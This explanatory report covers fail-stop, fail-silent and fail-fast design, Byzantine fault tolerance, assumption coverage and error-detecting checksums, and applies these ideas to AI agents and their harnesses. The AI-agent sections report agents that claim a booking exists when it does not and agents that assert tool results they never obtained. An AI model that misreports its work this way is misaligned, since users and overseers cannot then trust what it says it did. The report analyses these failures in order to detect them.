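# Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast: making failures detectable in computer systems and AI agents

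## What it means for a component to fail

Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast are names for computer components that stop when something goes wrong inside them. The component may be a processor, a disk, a program or a whole online service. The names come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably trust. Stopping is preferable to producing wrong results because whoever relies on the component can notice that it has stopped and switch to a spare, try again or call for help. If the component keeps running and gives wrong answers, people and programs use them, and the damage spreads before anyone looks for it.

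Stating that preference precisely requires some vocabulary, because "it failed" could refer to a defect in a chip or to a cash machine dispensing the wrong amount. Researchers began to settle the terms in 1980, when two professional bodies set up a joint committee for the purpose. The fullest version appears in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004.

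### From fault to failure

Suppose a bank's computer stores an account balance of $500.00 as a whole number of cents, 50,000, in binary. A stray particle strikes the memory chip and flips one bit, worth 1,048,576, from 0 to 1. The stored balance is now 1,098,576 cents, or $10,985.76.

In the 2004 vocabulary, a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Here the fault is the particle strike. An error is any part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, in this case the wrong number in memory. So far nobody outside the machine has received anything wrong. A failure is an event that occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. Here that happens when the customer looks up the balance and reads $10,985.76, or withdraws money the account does not hold.

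Many errors never get that far. The computer may overwrite the bad number before any program reads it, which removes the error. Or the hardware may catch it. A memory with parity stores one extra bit beside each word of data, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. A single flip makes the count odd, and the memory can raise an alarm when the processor next reads the word. Two flips in the same word make the count even again, so parity misses them. An error that sets off an alarm is called detected, and one that is present but undetected is called latent.

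A fault can also lie dormant, as a programming mistake does until some input or coincidence of timing activates it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced an October 2025 outage of its DynamoDB database service to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two activities happen to run in an unlucky order. Once active, the bug produced an empty entry in the internet's address system where the address of a regional DynamoDB service should have been, and the automation failed to repair it. The bug was the fault, the empty entry was the error, and the failure was that customers' programs could no longer find the database.

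Where the chain begins and ends depends on where we draw the system's boundary, because each component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. When the memory chip sends the wrong balance to the processor, the chip has already failed, since the processor is its user. For the bank's program, the same event is an external fault, which puts a wrong figure into the program's state and then onto the screen.

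Amazon's storage service S3 went through such a chain on Sunday 20 July 2008. Its servers kept track of one another by gossip, in which each server passes information to a few others, which pass it on. All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, attributed the outage to single-bit corruption in those messages. In a longer explanation quoted by Data Center Knowledge, Amazon said that a handful of messages each had one wrong bit and were "still intelligible", but carried false information about the state of the system. The servers could have discarded the messages if the damage had made them unreadable. S3 was down for about eight hours (Claburn, 2008, *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*), and online companies that kept their files there went down too.

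Deciding whether a system has failed involves judgement. Avižienis and colleagues judge the service by the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do, rather than by the written specification. A program can meet its specification in full and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification itself contained a fault. People may discover this only from the consequences, and they may disagree about it. The 2004 paper therefore calls failures "subjective and disputable".

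People could easily disagree about whether a commercial search service that Ye and Dang (2026) examined in *SilentProbe* had failed. Their query filtered people by seniority and company size. The service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" and none for "vice_president", with the same success code and no error message both times. The vendor's list of permitted terms contains "vp", so in a narrow sense zero is the right answer to the second query, but it is plainly wrong for anyone who wants to know how many vice-presidents there are. When Ye and Dang wrote the range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of the comma the vendor expects, the count rose to 160,884. The service returned exactly the same number with no size filter, so it had apparently dropped the filter without notice.

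### AI agents and the harness

The same vocabulary now has to cover AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, does everything else.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

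The usage of "harness" and "scaffold" is not quite settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for discussing failure because it divides the agent into a model, whose output varies from run to run, and a program that engineers can write and test like any other.

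The message that ends the loop doesn't prove that the agent completed the task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent's tools can also fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, a 2026 paper about agents that reach their tools through a shared protocol called MCP, applies the 2004 terms and counts the failure of a tool server as an external fault for the program that calls it.

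People can also disagree about the function of an AI agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's failure as a violation of its specification, which lists the goal, the conditions that must hold, the actions the agent may take and the budget. This makes failures easier to label, but any mistake in the specification carries over to the labels. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task. The model failed the test as written, but in Anthropic's view it found a better solution for the customer. This looks like a failure under the definition of Wang and colleagues. Under the 2004 definition, it depends on whether the system exists to help the traveller or to apply the airline's rules, and the airline and its passengers might disagree about that.

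### Four viewpoints on a failure

Avižienis and colleagues describe any given failure from four viewpoints: domain, detectability, consistency and consequences.

A failure's domain describes what went wrong with the service. The information is wrong in a content failure, and it arrives too early or too late in a timing failure. When both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. After a halt, users see no further activity, and the output may freeze at its last value or stop entirely. An erratic component keeps producing output, but the output is disorderly. For example, a network card may flood its neighbours with meaningless messages, which engineers call babbling.

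A failure is detectable if users are warned of it. Some mechanism has to check the service and signal any failure, and that mechanism can itself give a false alarm or miss a real failure. A failure therefore goes unsignalled either because nobody built a check or because the check did not work. Warnings make a large difference to AI agents. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

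Consistency matters once a system has two or more users. If the customer and the bank clerk both read the same wrong balance, $10,985.76, the failure is consistent. If the cash machine reads a damaged copy of the record and the branch reads a good one, the failure is inconsistent, even though one of them is getting correct service. Inconsistent failures are usually called Byzantine. They are awkward because users can no longer assume that everyone else received what they did. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* had to guard against a faulty process that sends different write requests to two storage units, leaving stored copies that disagree.

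The consequences of a failure range from minor, where the harm is comparable to the benefit of having the service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison. The levels in between depend on the application. Much the same physical fault can have minor or catastrophic consequences. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue airliner flying from Cancun to New Jersey pitched downwards without any command. The crew regained control, but 15 passengers went to hospital, and Airbus's preliminary assessment found that a malfunctioning flight-control computer had probably contributed, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*. Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. The warning covered about 6,000 jets, according to Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

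The table applies the four viewpoints to six failures. The S3 entry describes what passed between the servers; customers experienced the same incident as an outage.

| Failure | Domain | Detectability | Consistency | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit turns a $500.00 balance into $10,985.76 | Content | Unsignalled | Consistent, if everyone reads the same record | Minor if the bank corrects it before anyone spends the money |
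| A tool misses its time limit and the harness reports a timeout | Timing (late) | Signalled | One user | Usually minor: the agent can try again |
| A server's clock freezes | Halt (stuck output) | Unsignalled | Consistent | Depends on which programs use the time |
| Corrupted status messages in S3 (Data Center Knowledge) | Content | Unsignalled | Inconsistent: only a handful of messages were wrong | About eight hours of outage |
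| A search for "vice_president" returns zero results (Ye and Dang) | Content | Unsignalled | One user | A false count in someone's analysis |
| An agent reports a booking that does not exist (Anthropic) | Content | Unsignalled | One user | A traveller with no seat |

### Names for ways of failing

A designer cannot promise that a component will never fail, but can restrict how it fails. The set of ways in which a component may fail is its failure semantics. The most permissive semantics allows arbitrary failures, which place no restriction on the component's behaviour. Many engineers also call these failures Byzantine, because a component that may do anything may also give different users different information. This report uses "Byzantine" in that wider sense from here on.

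Avižienis and colleagues (2004) define a fail-controlled system as one that fails only in the ways its specification allows, and only to an acceptable extent. Most of the other names refer to one of those permitted ways. A system whose failures are all halts is called fail-halt or fail-stop. Within that group, a fail-passive system freezes its output and a fail-silent system stops producing any. Frozen output is harder to detect because it can look normal. A nurse who sees a blank thermometer display will fetch another thermometer, but may mistake a display stuck at 37.0 for a healthy patient's reading.

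Fail-stop also has an older and stricter meaning. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, introduced a processor that halts on any internal failure, before the effects are visible to other processors. Schneider's 1984 paper states that other processors must also be able to detect the halt and read part of the halted processor's storage, which must survive the failure. A fail-silent component guarantees neither. Other components stop receiving messages from it and have to work out whether it has halted or is only slow. From here on, "fail-stop" has the strict meaning.

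The term "fail-fast component" comes from writing about commercial systems. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, asked that a software module either function correctly or detect the fault, signal the failure and stop. "Fast" refers to the short delay between the fault and its detection. Gray also distinguished reliability, by which he meant not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing in time. A module that stops as soon as it detects a fault remains reliable in this sense but is no longer available. In the 2004 vocabulary, reliability means continuity of correct service, so an unplanned stop counts against it.

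Two other terms, fail-safe and fail-operational, describe how a failure affects the people and equipment around the system. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping often keeps a failure minor, as when a railway signal turns red, but an aircraft in flight can't safely stop. In that case engineers want a fail-operational system, which keeps delivering the essential service after a failure.

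These definitions include the phrase "to an acceptable extent" because a real fail-silent computer will occasionally output a wrong value. A design's coverage is the probability that a failure, when it occurs, is detected or takes the form the design assumed. A claim that a component is fail-silent means little without at least a rough estimate of its coverage.

### Two meanings of "silent"

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when the component delivers no service at all. This kind of failure is at least manageable, because the component sends no false information.

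In current writing about software and AI, "silent failure" means nearly the reverse. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call a failure silent when a tool call appears to succeed, the information it returns is incomplete or otherwise insufficient for the task, and the downstream user or agent gets no adequate notice of this. In their example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) likewise distinguishes silent failures from easily visible ones, in which a tool returns an error, times out or sends malformed data.

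In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the silence is instead in the agent's own answer. When a tool breaks, the agent confidently asserts a result it never obtained rather than reporting that the data was unavailable. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls any failure silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. This class is wider because it includes failures where an alarm went off but was lost on the way. Wu considers failures most dangerous when the language model turns the error into fluent, believable text for the user, and he calls these "fail-plausible".

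In both the old sense and the new one, the failed component raises no alarm, which may be how the confusion arose. If the component is dead, anyone waiting for its output can set a time limit and act when the limit passes, but a time limit doesn't catch a wrong answer that arrives on time and looks right.

From here on, "fail-silent" describes only a component that delivers either correct output or none. Wrong service with no warning is called an "unsignalled failure", even where the author under discussion calls it silent. The one exception is "silent data corruption", a term too well established among hardware engineers to replace. It means data or results that hardware or software has made wrong without raising an error.

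## Choosing which failure behaviour a design may rely on

A spare computer protects a service only against the kinds of failure the designer planned for, so the designer has to choose how severe a failure to assume before deciding how many spares to buy. Assuming that failures will be mild makes the design cheaper, but increases the risk that a computer will fail in a way the designer didn't plan for.

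### From crash to arbitrary failure

Engineers usually rank assumptions about failure in four steps, from mildest to most severe. A component with crash failures stops responding until someone restarts it. With omission failures, it drops some responses. With timing failures, it may also deliver a correct response too early or too late. With arbitrary failures, it may do anything, including giving a wrong answer on time. Each step includes the ones before it, since a crash is a continuing omission and an omission can be treated as an infinitely late response. Fail-stop in the strict sense is milder than crash because it adds guarantees about detection and storage.

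The more ways a component can fail, the more work it takes to write a program that uses it. Suppose a program asks a server for a customer's balance and gets no reply. If the server can only crash or drop responses, and the network has a known maximum delay, the program can wait until a reply can no longer arrive and then safely ask again. If the server can also be late, the old reply may arrive while the program is waiting for another customer's balance, so the program has to number its requests and discard stale replies. If the server can fail arbitrarily, the balance may be wrong. Deadlines and numbering don't help with that, so the program needs other sources to compare.

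In 1992, David Powell, a dependability researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, put this ranking in terms of probability. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) restates the argument. Every crash is also an omission, so the assumption "this component fails only by omission" must be true at least as often as "this component fails only by crashing". "This component may do anything" is always true, because it rules nothing out. But the assumptions most likely to be true also make it hardest to build a working system.

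A designer can sometimes make a component's failures milder, for example by adding a checksum to each message. A checksum is a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver discards the message, so a wrong message becomes a missing one. Checksums would have let receivers discard the corrupted messages in Amazon's 2008 S3 outage.

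### How many units it takes

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, shows that a service can survive k failures by running k + 1 identical copies of its program on separate computers, if the computers are fail-stop and all process the same requests in the same order. Any output they produce is correct, so users can take it from any copy, and one copy is still running after k halts. k + 1 copies are also enough for fail-silent units, provided that users can tell when a unit has gone silent for good.

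A unit can safely treat another's silence as a crash only if message delays and reaction times have guaranteed limits. In Powell's account, unit P sends unit Q a message and waits for an answer. If the network always delivers within a time Δ and Q always reacts within a time σ, P can declare Q dead after waiting 2Δ + σ. With 5 milliseconds for delivery and 20 for the reaction, P waits 30 milliseconds. If those limits aren't guaranteed, P cannot distinguish a stopped Q from a slow message. Two units are then no longer enough to survive one crash, because when the network between them stalls, each may declare the other dead and carry on alone, and their records will diverge.

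The usual remedy is to let a group act only when a majority of its members can reach one another, since two majorities cannot exist at once. Surviving k crashes then takes 2k + 1 computers. According to a table in Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog on distributed computing, a system can survive the crash of all but one of its computers if message delays have a known bound, but only of fewer than half if delays may exceed that bound for a while. Reliable crash detection therefore reduces the number of computers needed to survive one crash from three to two.

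Tolerating k units that give wrong values also takes 2k + 1 units, but for a different reason. If k units give the same wrong answer, k + 1 correct ones outvote them, whereas k correct ones would only tie. This relies on all the healthy units giving the same answer, which they will do only if they start from the same input. Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that this is hard to ensure, because each reading comes from a single device, and a faulty device can give different readings to different computers. Connecting all the computers to the same wire doesn't solve this, because the device may put out a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some computers will read as 0 and others as 1.

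This happened to a Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, recounts that one of the four control computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later another dropped out, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed as well. All four computers and the links between them were healthy. The fault was a crack through a diode in a box that sent messages to all four. The cracked diode behaved like a capacitor and weakened the first bits of each message, so whether a computer's receiver registered them depended on its own threshold. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, describes the same hazard in a car with electronic brakes. If a brake command is slightly out of tolerance, the two left wheels may accept it while the two right wheels reject it, which makes the car turn.

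To withstand k units that may fail in this way, the healthy units have to compare what they received, which takes 3k + 1 units in all. Lamport and his co-authors first show why three units cannot withstand one fault. Suppose unit A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. In the first case, A is healthy and sends "open" to both, but C is faulty and tells B that the order was "close". B must open, because a healthy A ordered it. In the second case, A is faulty and sends "open" to B and "close" to C, and C truthfully reports "close" to B. B has received the same messages as in the first case, so it opens again. By the same reasoning C closes, so the two healthy units do opposite things.

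A fourth unit, D, removes the ambiguity. B, C and D each hold three reports of A's order, one received directly and two passed on by the others, and each follows the majority. If A is healthy, at most one report is false, so the majority is still "open". If A is faulty, B, C and D are healthy and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision, though not necessarily a sensible one. More generally, 3k units cannot withstand k faulty ones. If they could, three computers could each simulate k of the units and so withstand one faulty computer, which is impossible.

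The proof assumes that a faulty unit can misreport the messages it received. If the units attach unforgeable signatures to their messages, C can no longer misreport what A sent, and with bounded delays a replicated service again needs only 2k + 1 units.

| What the designer assumes about a failed unit | Units needed for k failures | For k = 1 | For k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, and others can tell that it has stopped | k + 1 | 2 | 3 |
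| Silent, but others may mistake slowness for a stop | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gives wrong values, but all healthy units share the same input | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Arbitrary, with unsigned messages | 3k + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Having enough computers doesn't help unless they also run the exchange of reports. The Shuttle had four, but Driscoll holds that no amount of redundancy is enough without such an exchange. The exchange adds overhead. In the basic algorithm of Lamport and colleagues, distributing a single value takes nine messages with four units and 156 with seven, unless the seven combine some of them. They conclude that the only way to reduce this overhead is to assume something about how components fail.

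### Assumption coverage

What if the assumption is wrong? Let X stand for everything the designer has assumed, for example that units fail only by crashing. Powell writes the probability that the system works as

Pr(works) = Pr(works if X holds) × Pr(X holds) + ε

The probability that X holds is called the assumption coverage. The term ε is the probability that X is false and the system works anyway, by luck. Designers can't rely on luck, so the coverage is the highest probability of working that they can promise. A proof that the system works whenever X holds raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't raise the coverage.

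Powell illustrates this with a ten-hour mission and units that each fail once every five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the probability q that a given unit fails during the mission is about 2.3 in 10,000. Let p be the probability that a failing unit crashes cleanly. The arithmetic below is first-order (it keeps only the largest terms) and assumes that units fail independently and that nobody repairs them during the mission.

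A two-unit design that relies on clean crashes is lost if either unit fails in some other way, with probability about 2q(1 − p), or if both units fail, which adds about q². A four-unit design that assumes nothing about how units fail withstands any single failure but is lost when two units fail. Four units form six pairs, so the probability of this is about 6q². The table gives the expected number of lost missions per billion for these designs and for designs meant to withstand two failures.

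| Design | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 230,000 | 230,000 | 230,000 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Two units, relying on clean crashes | 230,000 | 4,600 | 510 | 98 | 52 |
| Three units, relying on clean crashes | 340,000 | 6,800 | 680 | 68 | 0.01 |
| Four units, any failure | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Seven units, any failure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

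If every failure is a clean crash, a design with two units uses half the hardware of one with four and is six times as reliable, because it has only one pair of units that can fail instead of six. Setting the two formulas equal gives 1 − p = 2.5q, so the two-unit design is more reliable only if p exceeds about 0.9994, which means that fewer than about six failures in 10,000 are of any other kind. When p falls below about 0.5, two units are less reliable than one, because a failure of another kind in either unit can ruin the mission.

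Adding a third unit that the designer trusts to fail only by crashing can also reduce reliability. It helps only if p is above about 0.9998. Below that, the added chance of a bad failure outweighs the added protection against a second crash.

Real components can easily miss these thresholds. For components with no error detector, Kopetz gives a rough ratio of 50 fail-silent failures to one of another kind, which makes p about 0.98. At that value, the two-unit design loses nearly 30 times as many missions as the four-unit design.

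The threshold also depends on how often units fail. Since 1 − p has to be smaller than 2.5q, the crash assumption has to be more nearly true for more reliable hardware. If each unit has a 1% chance of failing, the two-unit design is better when p is above 0.975. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of about 0.01% at Google for processors that compute wrong results, against 4% a year for ordinary server failures. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but taken at face value they put p at about 0.9975, which is high enough for the 1% units but too low for Powell's ten-hour mission.

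### The other assumptions in the design

A two-unit design relies on other assumptions besides clean crashing. Powell's list also includes limits on the number of failures and on message delays, and each assumption has its own coverage.

The coverage for delays is the probability that one message arrives in time, raised to the power of the number of messages, so it shrinks quickly as messages are sent. If one message in a billion is late and the units exchange 1,000 a second, they send 36 million in ten hours, with a 3.5% chance that at least one is late. A late message need not cause a disaster, but it can make a working unit appear to have failed, and it is far more likely than any of the failures in the table. This is a good reason to add a third unit and a majority rule on an ordinary network.

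Whether more than k machines fail is also a matter of probability. Frank and colleagues object to the usual claim that a protocol is safe with up to k faults and guarantees nothing beyond that, because more than k machines can always fail. They calculated the odds for Raft, a widely used protocol that lets a group of machines keep identical records as long as the machines fail only by crashing, and for PBFT, which does the same when machines may fail arbitrarily. If each machine has a 1% chance of failure, three machines running Raft have a 99.97% chance of working correctly, and four running PBFT have a 99.94% chance. As in Powell's example, the design that assumes less about how machines fail is slightly less reliable when they fail only by crashing.

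They also found that systems that tolerate the same number of faults can differ in how likely they are to stop or to be wrong. Five machines running PBFT tolerate one fault, the same as four, but four machines have to agree before the group acts, instead of three. This reduces the chance that healthy machines end up with conflicting records by a factor of about 60, and raises the chance that the group gets stuck by a factor of 1.67. The fifth machine is therefore worth adding for anyone who prefers a halt to a wrong answer.

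A large system may contain many such groups, and all of them have to stay within their limits. *Boosting Byzantine Protocols in Large Sparse Networks with High System Assumption Coverage* (2022) therefore multiplies the coverages of all the groups to get the coverage of the whole system. Each four-unit group in the table has a loss probability of 3.1 in 10 million, so the probability of losing at least one of a thousand such groups is about 3.1 in 10,000, which is higher than the loss probability of one unprotected unit.

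The assumption that units fail independently is probably the weakest. Every q² in the arithmetic comes from multiplying two probabilities as though the failures were unrelated. Kopetz warns about units that share a power supply, an oscillator or an earth connection, and argues that a single chip must count as one unit however many processors are on it. Frank and colleagues add software updates, which reach many machines at once, and security holes common to a whole class of hardware. If one failure in a hundred takes out every unit together, every design with more than one unit loses about 2,300 more missions per billion, which is seven times the entire risk of the four-unit design. The choice between two units and four then hardly matters unless p is quite low, and the money is better spent on a separate power supply.

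### How designers settle the question

Schneider advises designing life-critical systems to tolerate arbitrary failures and says that assuming fail-stop failures is enough for most other applications. Lamport and colleagues likewise accept the full overhead of tolerating arbitrary failures only where a system needs extremely high reliability.

In practice, designers often mix assumptions. Powell describes GUARDS, a European architecture from the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear submarine propulsion, whose assumptions depended on the number of computers. With four computers, it assumed arbitrary failures. With three, it added authentication codes to messages. With two, it assumed they would fail only by crashing and gave each the means to check itself. Delta-4, an earlier system for factories and offices, made different assumptions about parts of the same machine. The main computer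 could fail in any way, but the small controller that connected it to the network checked itself and was assumed to fail only by crashing. A strong assumption is much easier to justify for a small, simple part than for a whole computer.

Kopetz wants all of this written down in a fault hypothesis, which he considers the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. It states which units fail as a whole, how they may fail and how often, how other units detect a failure, and how long recovery takes. It should also lead to a plan for when the hypothesis turns out to be false, for example because an electrical disturbance knocks out all communication and several computers at once.

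The hardest entry to fill in is p, the probability that a failure is a clean crash. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, estimates that a designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours with the system in question, while safety-critical requirements typically allow one failure in 10 million to a billion hours. When such a designer says that a failure can't happen, it means only that they haven't seen it in that time. Measuring p from field records also takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that p is above 0.9994, engineers would need to observe about 5,000 failures in a row that were all clean crashes. If each unit fails once every five years, that would take 25,000 unit-years of operation.

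## Building a computer that halts on error, and testing it

Few designers can wait for 5,000 natural failures. They can instead build in error detection that turns most of the computer's failures into halts, then cause faults deliberately and count how many escape detection.

### The three fail-stop properties

Schneider names the three properties in the strict definition of fail-stop: halt on failure (the processor halts before others can see a wrong result), failure status (others can detect the halt) and stable storage (part of the storage survives and stays readable). A halted processor loses everything it held outside its stable storage.

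Suppose two computers run a bank's accounts, and the first one fails halfway through moving $100 from one customer to another. Without halt on failure, the first computer may write a wrong balance, and the second will carry on from that balance. Without failure status, the second computer may never take over, or it may take over while the first is still running and move the money twice. Without stable storage, the second computer can detect the failure and take over, but it has no record of whether the $100 has already left the first account.

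Programming is much easier when all three properties hold. The program must save enough state to stable storage, at sensible points, for another processor to continue its work. An application that needs N processors can then survive f failures if it has N + f processors. But real processors have none of these properties, and Schneider considers most real processors poor approximations of fail-stop ones.

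### Schneider's construction

Schneider's 1984 paper builds an approximation out of ordinary processors that may fail in any way. To withstand k failures, k + 1 processors each run a copy of the program, and another 2k + 1 each hold a copy of the stable storage. Other processors can read only the stable storage, so a faulty program copy does no visible harm until it writes there. The construction therefore checks every write:

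1. All the program copies reach the same write at the same time on their synchronised clocks. Each sends its request, stamped with that time, to every storage copy. An agreement protocol of the kind Lamport and colleagues devised ensures that all healthy storage copies receive the same request, even from a faulty sender.
2. Each storage copy waits for a fixed period, long enough for every request with that time stamp to arrive.
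3. If it then holds exactly one request from each of the k + 1 program copies, and all the requests are identical, it performs the write.
4. Otherwise it sets a variable called "failed" to true, sends "halt" to every program copy and accepts no more writes. A program copy halts when it has received "halt" from k + 1 storage copies.

To read a value, a processor queries all the storage copies and uses the value that at least k + 1 of them return. It reads the variable "failed" the same way to find out whether the program has halted.

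For k = 1 this takes two program copies and three storage copies, five processors in all. (The paper gives the total as 3k + 1, which would be four, but k + 1 and 2k + 1 add up to 3k + 2.) Suppose the storage copies hold a balance of 50,000 cents and the customer withdraws $100. The first program copy requests a new balance of 40,000. A bit has flipped in the second copy's memory, so it requests 1,088,576. Because the requests differ, the storage copies keep the old balance, set "failed" and halt both program copies. Another processor can then read 50,000 and process the withdrawal again, so nobody has to work out which copy was right. If the second copy had stopped instead, only one request would have arrived in time, and the result would have been the same.

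A faulty storage copy does less damage. It may return a wrong balance, but the other two outvote it. It may also send "halt" for no reason, but a program copy ignores a single such message. Storage needs three copies because it has to keep giving correct answers after a failure, while the program needs only two because it can stop when they disagree.

If both program copies fail and request the same wrong balance, the storage copies receive two identical requests and write that balance. A larger k makes this less likely, but with any finite amount of hardware, enough failures can disable all the error detection. Schneider therefore calls the result a k-fail-stop processor, which behaves like a fail-stop processor unless k + 1 or more of its components fail. The design also requires that the network deliver messages undamaged, that receivers can verify who sent them, and that copies fail independently.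 Copies with the same bug don't fail independently.

Schneider's design needs many processors. An application that needs ten processors and must survive one failure takes eleven fail-stop processors, each built from five ordinary ones, for a total of 55. If one machine is fast enough to hold a storage copy for all eleven, three machines can do all the storage and the total falls to 25. Running three copies of everything and taking a majority vote would take 30. The design may not suit tight deadlines, because a halted task has to move to another processor, whereas voting continues through a failure without a pause. It also runs the agreement protocol at every access to stable storage. Schneider thought the design might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications.

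### Cheaper ways to detect an error

The most common shortcut keeps the two program copies and drops the triplicated storage. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, call it pair-and-compare. Two processors receive the same inputs, and a simple comparator reports a failure whenever their outputs differ. The design now depends on that single comparator, but it is much simpler than a processor. The main attraction is that the processors can be mass-produced ones, which are cheap enough to keep spares in stock, so an operator can replace a failed unit at once and diagnose it later. A service built from two such pairs can run on one while the other awaits repair, and Saltzer and Kaashoek note that designers who can repair failed units rarely use more than two pairs.

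Pair-and-compare doubles the hardware. For data that a computer only stores or transmits, a checksum can detect errors with much less extra hardware. An ordinary checksum doesn't protect a calculation, because a calculation is supposed to change the data. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) introduced a kind of checksum that stays valid through matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in weather forecasting, image processing and neural networks.

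Take the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Huang and Abraham add a row to A that holds the sums of its columns, (4, 6), and a column to B that holds the sums of its rows, (11, 15). They then multiply the enlarged matrices in the usual way:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

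The multiplication itself produces the checksums, which match the sums of the rows and columns. If a fault turns the 43 into 47, row 2 adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 to 66 instead of 62. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

The check adds little running time because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, while computing and comparing the checksums takes about n² operations. Prata, Rela and colleagues measured 2.2% of extra running time for matrices of 200 by 200 and 0.3% for 1,000 by 1,000 in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*. On graphics processors, a version called FT-GEMM adds 8.89% on average, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026). That paper also mentions Freivalds' test, which checks a finished product C = AB without any preparation. The test multiplies C by a random column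 of numbers r and compares the result with A(Br), which takes about n² steps.

Rounding makes all these checks less exact. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, and the check has to allow some tolerance. *V-ABFT* (2026) points out that too small a tolerance raises false alarms, while too large a tolerance misses real errors. Huang and Abraham would often rather have a false alarm from a large rounding error than an inaccurate result.

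The problem is worse for neural networks, which often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Khosla (2026) explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the standard tolerance formula is invalid for numbers this coarse when each entry of the product sums 4,096 terms. Khosla instead measured the rounding error in 20,000 fault-free multiplications and chose a tolerance that should give about one false alarm per million. The check then caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. This 76% detection rate was below the 90% pass mark Khosla had set before collecting data. The check caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest digits, which altered entries by up to about 3%.

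A check can also miss the most glaring errors. A fault may produce the special value "not a number", and any greater-than comparison with it is false, so a program that rejects a result only if "the difference is greater than the tolerance" will accept it. Prata and colleagues had to add a separate test for this. A similar mistake with infinite values in Khosla's analysis code understated detection by up to 14 percentage points for some kinds of flip.

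### Distinguishing a stopped machine from a slow one

A halt helps only if the rest of the system notices it, and ordinary data centres don't guarantee a maximum delay, so a missed time limit doesn't prove that a machine has halted. Leners, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network*, note that a delayed request in a data centre can take several orders of magnitude longer than a normal one. From outside, a machine that will answer in 20 seconds looks the same as one that will never answer. Designers therefore set long limits, such as 60 seconds in Google's file system GFS and at least 12 in its lock service Chubby. Long limits reduce the number of working machines declared dead, but they keep users waiting when a machine has halted.

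One solution is to cut power to the suspected machine, which makes the failure report true whatever state the machine was in before. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". Schneider's construction has much the same effect. If a program copy is merely slow and its request misses the deadline, the storage copies set "failed" and accept no more writes, so from the outside the program has halted. The healthy storage copies also all agree on whether it has halted, whereas processors that rely on their own timeouts and unsynchronised clocks may disagree about whether another processor has.

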